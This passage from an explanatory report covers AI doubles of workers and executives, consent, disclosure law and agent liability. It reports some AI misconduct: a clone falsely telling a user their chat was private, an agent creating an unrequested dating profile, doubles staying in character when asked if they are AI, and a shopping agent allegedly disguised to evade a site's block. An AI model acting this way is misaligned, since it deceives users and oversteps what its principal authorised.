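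The two documents that colleague.skill produces are a useful starting point for dividing these claims. The company can fairly keep a procedure, such as the order in which an engineer checks new code, because a good handover note would contain it. The company has no comparable claim to her jokes or name, which add little to the checks and mainly make the software seem like her.

An employee's judgment is harder to divide between her and the company because both contributed to it. Suppose she delays any release that a certain team finishes on a Friday, because two such releases failed. She learned this from failures that hurt the company, but she noticed the pattern when others didn't. If the company writes the rule down, she can still use it elsewhere, but she may lose bargaining power because the company no longer needs her to apply it.

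That loss is a reason to pay her, even where the company has a right to the information. Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences supports "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their extracted skills produce. One person's share of a system built from hundreds of people's files would be difficult to calculate. A fixed fee for each named double would be much simpler.

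### What Chinese law requires

China has no law specifically on doubles of employees, so several general laws apply. Fu Jian, a lawyer quoted by City News Service, says that chat records, work emails and personal work habits all count as personal information. He warns that training an AI on them without proper consent could lead to up to seven years in prison. An employer without consent could try to argue that it needs the data to manage its staff, as it does for payroll. Luo and colleagues report intense debate over whether a double of a former employee could count as necessary for managing staff. The argument looks hard to win, because the company no longer manages the person and could usually preserve the same knowledge in a handover document.

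China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require lawful sources for training data and consent for any personal information in that data. A company that only writes a text file could argue that these requirements don't apply because it hasn't trained a model. But it would still have processed the employee's personal information, so its other obligations would remain.

The Civil Code protects personality rights, including rights in a person's name, image and reputation. Wang told Luo and colleagues that an AI-generated voice, linguistic style or image may infringe these rights if the public can recognise a specific person in it. Celebrities can meet this test more easily than accountants, whose style only a few colleagues would recognise. The Shandong double displayed the employee's name, so an employee who had not agreed to it would have had a simpler complaint.

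Two newer sets of rules sound more relevant than they are:

| Rules | Status | Likely effect on a text-only double at work |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on digital virtual humans | Draft published on 3 April 2026; consultation closed on 6 May | Probably outside the rules |
| Interim measures on human-like interactive services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Little, unless it offers continuing emotional interaction |

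The draft measures on digital humans would require separate consent before anyone uses sensitive personal information to model a person, and deletion once that person withdraws consent. Former employees need these protections, but the draft defines digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance, according to *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang 2026), and a text-only chatbot does not do this. The draft also covers services offered to the public, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, which would leave out a double that only staff can use. Digital Policy Alert's tracker lists the processing of comments as the latest stage, so employers should not treat the draft as binding law.

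The interim measures are binding, but they target AI that offers continuing emotional interaction, as the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They could well cover a commercial service offering doubles of former partners or dead parents, but almost certainly not a double that answers questions about annual leave.

### The "rights mirage"

Yang Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, argues that several bodies of law seem to protect employees against being copied, but each fails when an employee tries to use it. Chen, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, calls this a "rights mirage". Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, and an employer usually holds the employee's emails already. Data protection is stronger in some places than in others. Copyright and trade secret law often favour the employer, and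 the right of publicity rarely covers the working identity of someone who isn't famous. Contract law treats the employee's signature as consent, even if the employee had little choice.

The argument is weakest for a double that carries the employee's name, at least in China, where the Civil Code protects names and personal-information law covers the chat logs. It is much stronger once the company removes the name. Grammarly would have lost most of the value of Expert Review by removing names, but an employer loses almost nothing, because staff who need to fix the payroll system get an equally useful answer from an assistant called "Payroll Helper". The company can therefore remove the name, which is the part of the double that the law protects best, and still use the double to replace the worker.

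Employees also struggle to prove that a company has used their data, because they lose access to internal systems when they leave and, Yu says, many companies won't admit to it. A former video editor whom Luo and colleagues call Li Yao learned from former colleagues, nearly a year after she resigned, that her old employer was using a clone of her voice. She now spends evenings scrolling through advertisements to collect evidence, and new versions replace the ones that platforms delete. She can recognise her own voice, but an accountant whose rules of thumb were saved in an unnamed text file would have no similar way to identify the copy.

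Chen calls for notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance rather than a ban. Chen argues that unregulated copying may cause harm that companies don't fully bear, because employees may resist, share less knowledge and invest less in their skills. Deng's tool is an early example of that resistance. Some of the harm from it falls on the company, which may end up with a worse double and a worse archive if its staff have secretly emptied the documents it relies on.

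Notifying employees would be the easiest of these measures to introduce, and the others depend on it. If a company had to give each departing employee a list of the doubles and skills made from their files, with a copy of any that used their name, the accountant could check what she had agreed to, correct it or ask for payment. Without such a list, she may not know that the doubles or skills exist, so a right to withdraw consent is of little use to her.

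## Executives' doubles that talk to staff and customers: what must be disclosed

Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built a double of himself with Claude to help him write. He gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications. The Straits Times reports that the results impressed him so much that he opened the double, which he calls the "Jeremy Allaire skill", to Circle's more than 1,000 employees. Allaire clearly consented, because he made the double and chose how to use it. The person copied in the Shandong case was an employee with little power over the company, whereas Allaire runs Circle and the employees who talk to his double have less power than he does.

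While the double only drafted text, Allaire could correct it before anyone else read it. Employees who talk to the double directly may act on an answer he has never seen. The internal communications also carry more risk than before, because they could include one manager's excuse for missing a target, or plans for a department whose staff have not heard about them. A company should remove such material before giving staff access, because a model can reveal something it was instructed to keep secret.

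### Advice or a decision?

Circle's employees are unlikely to mistake the double for Allaire, since its name shows that it isn't him and they have to open it themselves. It is harder for them to know how much authority its answers have. Allaire told the newspaper that people can use it before they "bring something to me", which makes it a way to rehearse, like the "Dara AI" at Uber. But he also said that it is for everyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me".

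Suppose a product manager asks the double whether to delay a launch, and it advises her to go ahead. She has a guess about Allaire's opinion and still needs his decision under his first description of the double, but under the second she might reasonably think she already has his decision. Neither description makes the double's answers company decisions, so she would be wise to treat them as advice unless Circle has told her otherwise. Whether a customer could hold a company to a double's promise is a separate legal question.

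Wade Foster, the chief executive of the software company Zapier, has considered letting a bot trained on his writing advise staff. In an interview published with Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025), he said that the company would need disclaimers so that people didn't treat the bot's responses as "my directives". Some of its answers seemed better than his own, but others made him think, "I kind of disagree", and he suspected that other people might not have noticed anything wrong with those.

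Employees may trust a double because it is a copy of their boss, but even a convincing copy can misstate the boss's position. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about managers' doubles. One manager thought a double would carry more weight than an assistant because it is the leader's own clone and "not another person who might distort information". However, an assistant who isn't sure what the boss thinks can ask.

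The workshop participants also disagreed about who would take the blame. One manager imagined coming back from a trip and being blamed for things his double had said. A worker expected that if she revised her work on the double's advice and it went badly, she would be "the one who takes the fall". Both fears are reasonable when nobody has settled how much authority the double's answers carry. Another manager proposed approving certain kinds of decision in advance, letting her team check them with the double, and having it alert her to anything beyond those limits. Employees would then know which answers they could rely on, and a saved copy of the conversation would show what they had been told.

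### The Wade Test

Foster's bot came from an experiment on whether employees can tell their chief executive's words from a model's. For *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) worked with Zapier, an all-remote company with more than 700 employees. They trained the bot on Foster's Slack messages, emails and public statements, and collected questions from 105 employees. Foster and the bot both answered the questions, and employees then tried to tell which answers were his.

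Employees correctly identified the bot's answers 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, and attributed the other 41 per cent or so to Foster. According to Harvard Business Review, those who had been at the company for three years or more did only slightly better than newer employees, at 62 per cent against 58 per cent. The employees knew that some of the answers came from a machine and were trying to spot them. Since Zapier's staff work remotely, they may also know their chief executive's writing better than people who mostly hear him speak.

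Employees rated answers they believed to be AI-generated as less helpful, even when Foster had written them. This alone doesn't show that the belief lowered the rating, since an employee might have found an answer unhelpful first and therefore concluded that a bot had written it.

To deal with this problem, researchers in the second study showed 218 people in the United States answers in the style of company earnings calls, some from real chief executives and some from a model imitating them, and controlled which answers carried an AI label. The AI label lowered ratings whether an executive or the model had written the answer.

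The bot is a few model generations old, and employees would probably find a newer one harder to detect. The label's effect depends less on the technology but could weaken as people get used to such tools.

Together, the two results create a temptation for executives to hide the use of a double, since staff will often fail to notice that it wrote an answer and will think less of the answer if they are told. Choudhury advises telling them anyway, because employees who discover an undisclosed bot may start to suspect every message. He also advises against using AI for personal messages to people who know the executive well.

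Foster follows part of this advice. Everyone at Zapier knows that he uses AI to write, but he doesn't say so each time. He decides whether to use what the tool produces and says he must "stand by everything in the message". This is fair for drafts he has read, but it would not work for a double that replies by itself, because an employee couldn't tell from a general announcement whether Foster had seen the message she received.

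### Delphi's rules for public doubles

Many executives and experts also offer doubles to the public. Delphi, a company that raised $16 million in 2025, turns a person's content into a chatbot that can speak in their voice. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management and advises Delphi, has a "Lennybot" that holds about 100 conversations a day. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people who can't afford her fee to her double. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, charges $30 a month for access to his.

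Delphi's co-founder, Ladjevardian (2024), writes in *Digital Identity Protection* that people may make doubles only of themselves or of someone who has given explicit permission. Users must send a picture of themselves holding photo ID, and Delphi checks every user by hand. According to Delphi's help pages, an assistant can set up a double for someone who has approved it, but the company doesn't allow invented characters.

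These rules are much stricter than Grammarly's were for Expert Review, and they would stop most strangers from cloning an executive. But they don't show who is using the account a year later. *Mirror, mirror*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends a check at the start and strong authentication whenever someone later opens or changes a double. Delphi has also made exceptions for the dead. Its help pages say it supports only real people who consent, but Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* describes its "legends", which include Albert Einstein and Joan of Arc.

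The person being copied can add material, adjust the double's tone, export their data or delete everything. A "strictness" setting confines the double to subjects it has material on, and the double can give a prepared reply to questions the person would rather avoid. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that such settings can fully control a generative model. The influencer Caryn Marjorie had a similar problem with CarynAI, an early double of herself. She had not meant it to be sexually explicit, but it went along with fans who were, and she shut it down.

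Delphi's rule on labels is weaker than its rule on identity. Ladjevardian writes that Delphi's doubles "always admit they're AI if asked". That is better than staying in character when asked, as the doubles in *IMPersona* did, but someone who believes they are talking to the executive has no reason to ask. Ladjevardian's own double did more than the rule requires by introducing itself to Science News Explores as a digital clone.

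In *What is a "Clone"?*, Ladjevardian (2024) explains that he prefers "clone" to "chatbot" because he wants the product to represent a person's voice, personality and expertise. He has also compared doubles to books, as another way for people to experience somebody's thoughts. The comparison is reasonable for a double that explains what the person it represents has already published. But a Delphi double, unlike a book, lets its owner read what people say to it.

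### Who reads the conversation?

In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), a reporter asked Ladjevardian's double whether Ladjevardian had access to their chat. The double replied that the chat was totally private. The real Ladjevardian said he could read it and that the double's answer was probably due to a "bug".

The reporter knew they were talking to an AI, and still got a false answer on a point that could affect what a person chooses to reveal. Ladjevardian had written the year before that owners can either review all conversations or make users completely anonymous. Users need to know which option the owner has chosen, and they should learn it from a fixed notice because a model's answer is not reliable enough.

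Owners can also have a commercial interest in the conversations. Delphi suggests using a double to "qualify leads" (identify likely customers) and to add the information it collects to the owner's customer database. Someone who describes her failing business to a consultant's double to get cheap advice may not know that she is also helping the consultant decide whether to sell her something more expensive.

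The same uncertainty could do more damage at work. An employee might ask a chief executive's double how he would react to a complaint about her manager, or whether he would match a competitor's offer. If he can read the question, she has in effect told him. If the human resources department can read it but he can't, she may be worse off than if she had asked him directly. Allaire's staff would need to know who can read their questions before they could use his double freely.

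Some participants in Hu's workshops hoped a double would be a safer way to raise concerns that workers don't dare to put to a manager. Others liked the idea of someone listening who "will do something about it". These hopes are hard to combine, because acting on a concern requires a person to find out what the worker said. Participants also worried about surveillance. One company vice president thought workers might feel that they had two bosses, one of whom never stopped asking questions.

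In a worker's story from the workshops, she asks the double how to raise a subject, and it offers to pass the message on or let her do it herself. A real system could take this sensible approach by keeping conversations private by default and sending the manager only what the employee chooses to send. The employer would have to enforce that in the software, because a double's promise of privacy may be false, like the one Ladjevardian's double made.

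### Refusing the double and asking for the person

By Allaire's account, nobody at Circle has to use his double, but voluntary use can become an expectation. If he starts asking for the double's response to a proposal before he will discuss it, an employee who would rather not use the double loses some access to him.

Most of Circle's staff probably never had much access to its chief executive. No chief executive can regularly meet more than 1,000 people, so for a junior employee the alternative to the double may be no conversation at all. But a line manager with eight staff could talk to each of them every week, and a double that takes over those meetings replaces conversations the staff already had.

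Workers in Hu's study described what they would lose if a double stood in for their manager. One said weekly updates and casual chat help people make the good impression they need for a promotion. Others said they would take being handed to a double as a sign that their work was unimportant. One asked why he would respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. A manager wrote a story in which he could no longer recall the names and faces of new employees, because he saw their work only as a schedule on a screen.

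The stories described imagined situations, so they are better evidence of what people fear than of what would happen. Experience at Harvard Business School is consistent with those fears. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer who teaches more than 500 students a year, offered them meetings with his double. He told The Straits Times that this "didn't go very well" because the students wanted to meet him. The school's double of a professor seems easier to accept when it offers something extra, as in an online course where students practise a business pitch before they face a real investor.

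The five-condition test leaves open who decides when the real person must be present, and managers and workers can disagree even about routine events. The vice president in Hu's study thought introductory sessions for new staff were repetitive and entirely replaceable. A worker with less than two years' experience said this was when she would most want a real person, because a newcomer has so much to sort out.

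Dividing the session resolves part of the disagreement. A double or a recording can explain the expenses policy to everyone, but a person should still meet the newcomer, who doesn't yet know which questions to ask or whom to trust. If the manager and the worker still disagree, the worker's view deserves more weight, because the manager can usually get the worker's attention when he needs it, while the worker can't insist on getting the manager's.

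Because many workers would find it hard to object to a double, Hu's participants proposed a protected right to ask for "human-only" interactions. The right could sensibly guarantee a conversation with a person who has the authority to decide the matter, though not an hour with the chief executive for every employee. It could also forbid managers from holding the request against anyone. The case for it is strongest in appraisals, disciplinary meetings, redundancies and serious complaints, where the employee needs someone who can hear an explanation, change the decision and answer for it afterwards. Bad news about a job also calls for the manager's own attention, which even a well-written double can't supply.

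Julie Carpenter, a social scientist interviewed by Axios, thinks it could suggest "a lack of accountability at the very top" when executives use AI to make copies of themselves while workers fear that it will replace them. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, said he probably wouldn't clone himself, and that Box was working on agents that hold a whole company's knowledge. Such agents seem the better choice for questions about policy or past decisions, because employees get the same information and are less likely to mistake an agent's guess for an executive's order.

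### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act specifies when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act and changed some of the dates, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* sets out. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the substance of the transparency duties stayed the same.

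| Duty under Article 50 | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Make watermark detection work across different systems | 2 February 2027 |
| Label deepfakes and certain published texts | 2 August 2026 |

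The first duty matters most for a double that holds conversations. The provider must design the system so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with AI. A double that discloses this only when asked would not meet that standard. The Act makes an exception where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. This exception probably covers an employee who opens a tool called the "Jeremy Allaire skill", but it does not cover a customer who receives a message from "Jeremy". The Act also exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

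Under the Act, a company can be a "provider" if it builds a system for its own use under its own name, even if it doesn't sell it. An employer that builds a double from a general-purpose model and offers it to staff in the EU may therefore have to meet the disclosure duty itself.

A separate duty requires AI-generated text to carry a machine-readable mark. Software can detect the mark, but a person reading the email may not see it. The duty doesn't apply when AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists other exempt outputs, such as source code and very short strings of text, neither of which describes a full reply to a customer.

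The EU AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as an open letter from a bank's chief executive about the safety of deposits. Even that text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, so the deepfake rule can apply to a double that speaks in the executive's voice but not to one that only writes.

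Labeling a double doesn't settle who is responsible for what it says, and a wrong revenue figure is still wrong even if investors know a double gave it. Axios reports that some executives already use doubles on investor calls. The Rotman School of Management asks what would happen if shareholders claimed they had traded on an inaccurate statement that AI had written for a chief executive.

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that evaluate workers or influence promotion and dismissal. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. A double that scores employees on their conversations with it could count as high-risk, but one that only answers questions usually would not. The amendments postponed these rules until 2 December 2027.

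### What California's bot law requires

California's 2018 bot disclosure law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The person using the bot must also be trying to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

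The law therefore doesn't cover a double that answers staff questions about holidays or strategy, since no sale or election is involved. It defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so an account on which an executive approves every message probably isn't one. It applies to public-facing websites and apps, which excludes internal company tools and may exclude ordinary email. Among executives' doubles, it would apply most clearly to a public chatbot that poses as the executive to sell something.

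California's newer law on identifying AI-generated content covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't help someone who receives a written message. Science News Explores incorrectly describes the law as covering all AI-generated content.

### An email with a small footer

Suppose a customer in Dublin writes to Maria, the chief executive of a software company, to complain about repeated failures and threaten to cancel. Maria's double answers a minute later, without anyone at the company having read the complaint or the reply. The reply apologises, says "I've read your message carefully" and recommends a more expensive plan. It ends with Maria's name and the words "AI-assisted" in small grey letters.

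| Rule | Does it cover this email? | Does the footer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to tell people they are interacting with AI | Yes, because the double reads and replies by itself | Probably not; the words suggest that a person wrote it with help |
| EU duty to mark AI-generated text | Yes, and the duty falls on the provider | No; it requires a mark that software can read |
| EU duty to label published text | No, because the email is private | Not applicable |
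| California's bot law, if the customer were in Sacramento | Uncertain, because it is an email and someone must intend to deceive | Doubtful, because small grey letters are hardly conspicuous |
| Disclosure in the five-condition test | Yes | No; the customer doesn't know that she is dealing with a double |

The customer is misled even if she notices the footer. Many people use AI to tidy their writing, so she will probably assume that Maria read the complaint, decided what to offer and had some help with the wording. She may accept the more expensive plan because she thinks the chief executive has looked at her problem and believes the plan will fix it.

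The same footer would be accurate if Maria had read the complaint, asked a model for a draft, corrected it and sent it herself. The customer would then be dealing with Maria, and the EU duty to tell people they are interacting with AI probably wouldn't apply to the email. But the two emails look identical to the customer, so she can't tell from the footer whether Maria has seen her message, which is what she most needs to know.

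A more honest version would begin, "This reply comes from Maria's AI double. Maria has not read your message." It should also tell the customer whether the offer is final and how to reach a person who can deal with the complaint. The double would have to stop claiming to have read anything carefully on Maria's behalf, since a correct label above a false sentence leaves the customer to guess which to believe. The Wade Test suggests that the customer would find the labelled reply less helpful. But some of the goodwill Maria would lose came from the customer's belief that the chief executive had taken the trouble to answer her.

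## Agents acting in their user's name: authority and liability

Maria chose to let a double answer her customers, but an AI agent can also act in ways its user never expected. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an agent to help him and later found that it had put him on a dating site and was screening potential partners. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), which carries an AFP news agency report, describes his case.

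Luo's agent ran on OpenClaw, a tool that people connect to a model such as ChatGPT and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. Wellyanto and colleagues class it as a personalised agent rather than a double. It can still open accounts, spend money and agree to things, and other people may hold the user to what it does.

### Two profiles on MoltMatch

MoltMatch is a dating site where agents swipe and message on behalf of people. Luo had not asked for a profile there, but he had told his agent to join other platforms besides Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because he wanted to see what the agent could do. AFP paraphrases this instruction, so we don't know its exact wording, which would matter in a dispute. Luo said that he was looking for love but that the profile didn't show who he really was. The profile had not led to a match, so probably nobody had relied on it.

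AFP also found a popular profile for "June Wu", which had nine matches. Its photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She said she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile removed. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing her pictures. The dating site, the company behind it (Nectar AI) and X did not reply to AFP.

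Luo's agent took a broad instruction further than he expected. Chong had instructed nobody, and if Chun is right, a person chose to use her pictures, which makes her the victim of an impersonator who used an agent. The two cases should therefore not both be treated as agents running out of control.

### When one person's act counts as another's

The law already has rules for people who act through representatives. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, calls the representative the agent and the person represented the principal. An agent's act can bind the principal in three main ways.

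Actual authority, the power a principal gives an agent, covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. A human assistant given the same instruction by Luo could reasonably have joined a programmers' forum for him. A sensible assistant would have asked before creating a dating profile, which is much more personal.

Apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something the principal said or did. An agent can't create apparent authority simply by claiming to have permission. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves an employee in charge and privately forbids discounts. A customer who gets a small discount can normally rely on it, because the shopkeeper made the employee appear able to set prices.

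The third way is ratification, in which someone learns the important facts about an act done in their name and then accepts it. If the agent had bought Luo a paid membership and he had knowingly used it, he would have had trouble refusing the bill. Cancelling it as soon as he found out would not have ratified the purchase.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The *Restatement* defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for a principal. Agents owe their principals loyalty, and those who claim authority they don't have may have to compensate the people they mislead. Software can't agree to anything, owe a duty or pay damages. The *Restatement*'s commentary therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

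US contract law calls some programs "electronic agents", but this doesn't make them legal representatives either. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. A contract can form between such a program and a person, or between two programs, even if no human has seen the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

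These rules stop people from escaping a contract merely because software made it. They give less guidance on programs that act against their user's instructions. Their drafters mostly had in mind software that follows fixed rules and can't be persuaded to overpay, such as a system that reorders stock when a shelf is empty.

Treating an AI agent as a tool can leave its user worse off than an employer, who can sometimes show that an employee had neither actual nor apparent authority. If the agent ignores its user's instruction, a court may treat the instruction like a setting that didn't work. Courts have not yet settled how much of agency law they will apply to AI agents.

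The company that supplies the software is a legal person and can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a federal judge allowed claims under California law to continue in June 2026. The judge reasoned that Workday could be directly liable for its own activities on employers' behalf, whether or not the employers were also liable. She had not decided whether any discrimination occurred, but a provider whose software makes decisions can't assume that only its customers will be liable for them.

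### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known case about what a chatbot told a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page on the website that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

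Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

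The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, failed to take that care, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer.

An individual, like Air Canada, could not blame a double as a separate entity. The airline's duty of care is harder to extend to individuals, because it came from the relationship between a business and its customer. If Maria's double wrongly told the customer in Dublin that a more expensive plan would stop the failures, her company would be in much the same position as the airline. A consultant who charges for access to a double would be in a similar position. But Baldeo's son would have a very weak claim against his mother if her double gave him bad advice about coffee shops.

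Reasonable care would also mean different things for an airline, which can test a chatbot against its own fare rules, and a private person, who may be using a product they can barely inspect. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so other courts, even in Canada, can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### A car that sold for $1,000 too little

Suppose Elena, who lives in California, is selling a car worth $10,000. She sets up a double to answer messages from her account on a sales website and tells it to accept no less than that. It agrees to sell the car to Omar for $9,000. In the United States, sales of goods for $500 or more generally require a signed written record, and a message sent under her name could well count as one.

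| What happened | Does the sale bind Elena? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Omar thought he was writing to Elena | Probably | Elena loses $1,000 |
| Omar knew it was a double, and she had let it agree prices | Probably | Elena loses $1,000 |
| Omar knew it was a double and that she had to confirm the price | No | Nobody loses money |
| Omar tricked the double | She can cancel | Omar loses his bargain |
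| A stranger set up the double | No, unless she approves later | Omar, unless the stranger pays him back |

If Omar thought he was writing to Elena, apparent authority fits awkwardly, because he never considered whether a representative had permission. The simpler reason to hold her to the price is that she let software write in her name, from her account, and kept its limit secret. Backing out would not save her money, because a court could award Omar the difference between the car's value and the agreed price, which is the same $1,000.

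Omar knew about the double, but that doesn't release her either, since people can make contracts through software. What she led him to believe about its authority matters more. If she said in her advert that she confirmed every sale herself, the double's "yes" only gave her a price to consider. If she didn't mention confirmation, he could reasonably assume that a double she allowed to haggle could also finish the deal. A tenth off the asking price is ordinary haggling, but he would have a much weaker case at $900, because courts can release people from a contract when the other side had reason to know of a serious mistake.

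Omar might instead fake a notice from the website that Elena has lowered her minimum to $8,500. That is fraud, so she can cancel the sale. If he already has the car, she can return his $9,000 and take the car back, or let the sale stand and claim $1,000 from him. If he has resold it to an innocent buyer, that buyer can normally keep it, and Elena has to pursue Omar. But if he truthfully says that he can't afford more than $9,000 and the double accepts that price, he hasn't tricked anyone.

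In the last case, a stranger copies Elena's photographs, runs a double under her name and takes a $500 deposit from Omar. Elena did nothing to make Omar believe the double acted for her, so the sale doesn't bind her. Omar has a claim against the stranger for the deposit and arguably for the lost $1,000 bargain, if he can find them. Elena would be responsible if she learned what had happened and took the $9,000 anyway. She might also be responsible if she knew the fake was misleading buyers and didn't try to warn them.

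If the sale does bind her, Elena could try to recover her $1,000 from the provider, because its software failed to follow a clear instruction. But providers' terms often limit such claims, and few people would sue over this amount, so she would probably bear the loss.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Omar was happy to buy from a double, but Amazon objects to unauthorised agents using its customers' accounts. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant is a personalised agent, like Luo's, but Amazon alleges that it concealed what it was.

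Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). It also alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon claims that it set up a technical barrier that August and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity replied that Amazon was threatening users' choice and their right to an assistant, Customer Experience Dive reports.

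#### What the courts decided

In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to FindLaw's summary, she thought Amazon was likely to win because Comet had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

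On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

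The decision depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the customer's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon directly. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. That comparison would be much stronger for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and logs in from there with a customer's password, so the provider of such an agent could lose a case like this one.

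Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, which has not finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which Amazon says does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords.

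#### If the user acts, is the user to blame?

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on who "accesses" a computer. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for the customers, who may be breaking Amazon's rules if they are the ones using its website.

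A customer who knows that Amazon forbids shopping agents and uses one anyway can fairly be held responsible for that choice. But if Perplexity's Comet browser was disguised as Chrome, as alleged, Perplexity should answer for that, not the customer. Perplexity designed how the browser identifies itself, and a customer who asked for the cheapest batteries probably knew nothing about it.

Perplexity's comparisons also have different implications for liability. In public it defended the right to hire an assistant, while in court it likened Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. A hired human assistant can be liable for their own deception, but an autofill feature can't. If Comet is a tool, a person or company has to be responsible for how it presents itself.

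The case also complicates disclosure. When a double talks to a friend or an employee, a label lets that person decide whether to continue. But a label on Comet would let Amazon turn it away, even when the customer wants to use it. Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is that shoppers who use agents see fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputes. The Ninth Circuit thought that banning Comet from the site "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). That is a good reason to limit Amazon's power to refuse agents, but not a good reason to leave agents unlabelled.

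### Is anyone responsible when a double goes wrong?

Elena gave her double a clear instruction, but it did not follow it, and she lost $1,000. The law can determine who pays for that loss without determining who deserves blame. There may be no one to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The argument's first premise is that people are usually responsible for what they control and can foresee. An autonomous system may do something harmful that its user did not intend and its designers could not have predicted. The system can't be responsible either, since it can't understand that it did wrong or answer for it. If these claims are all true, nobody can appropriately be blamed for the harm.

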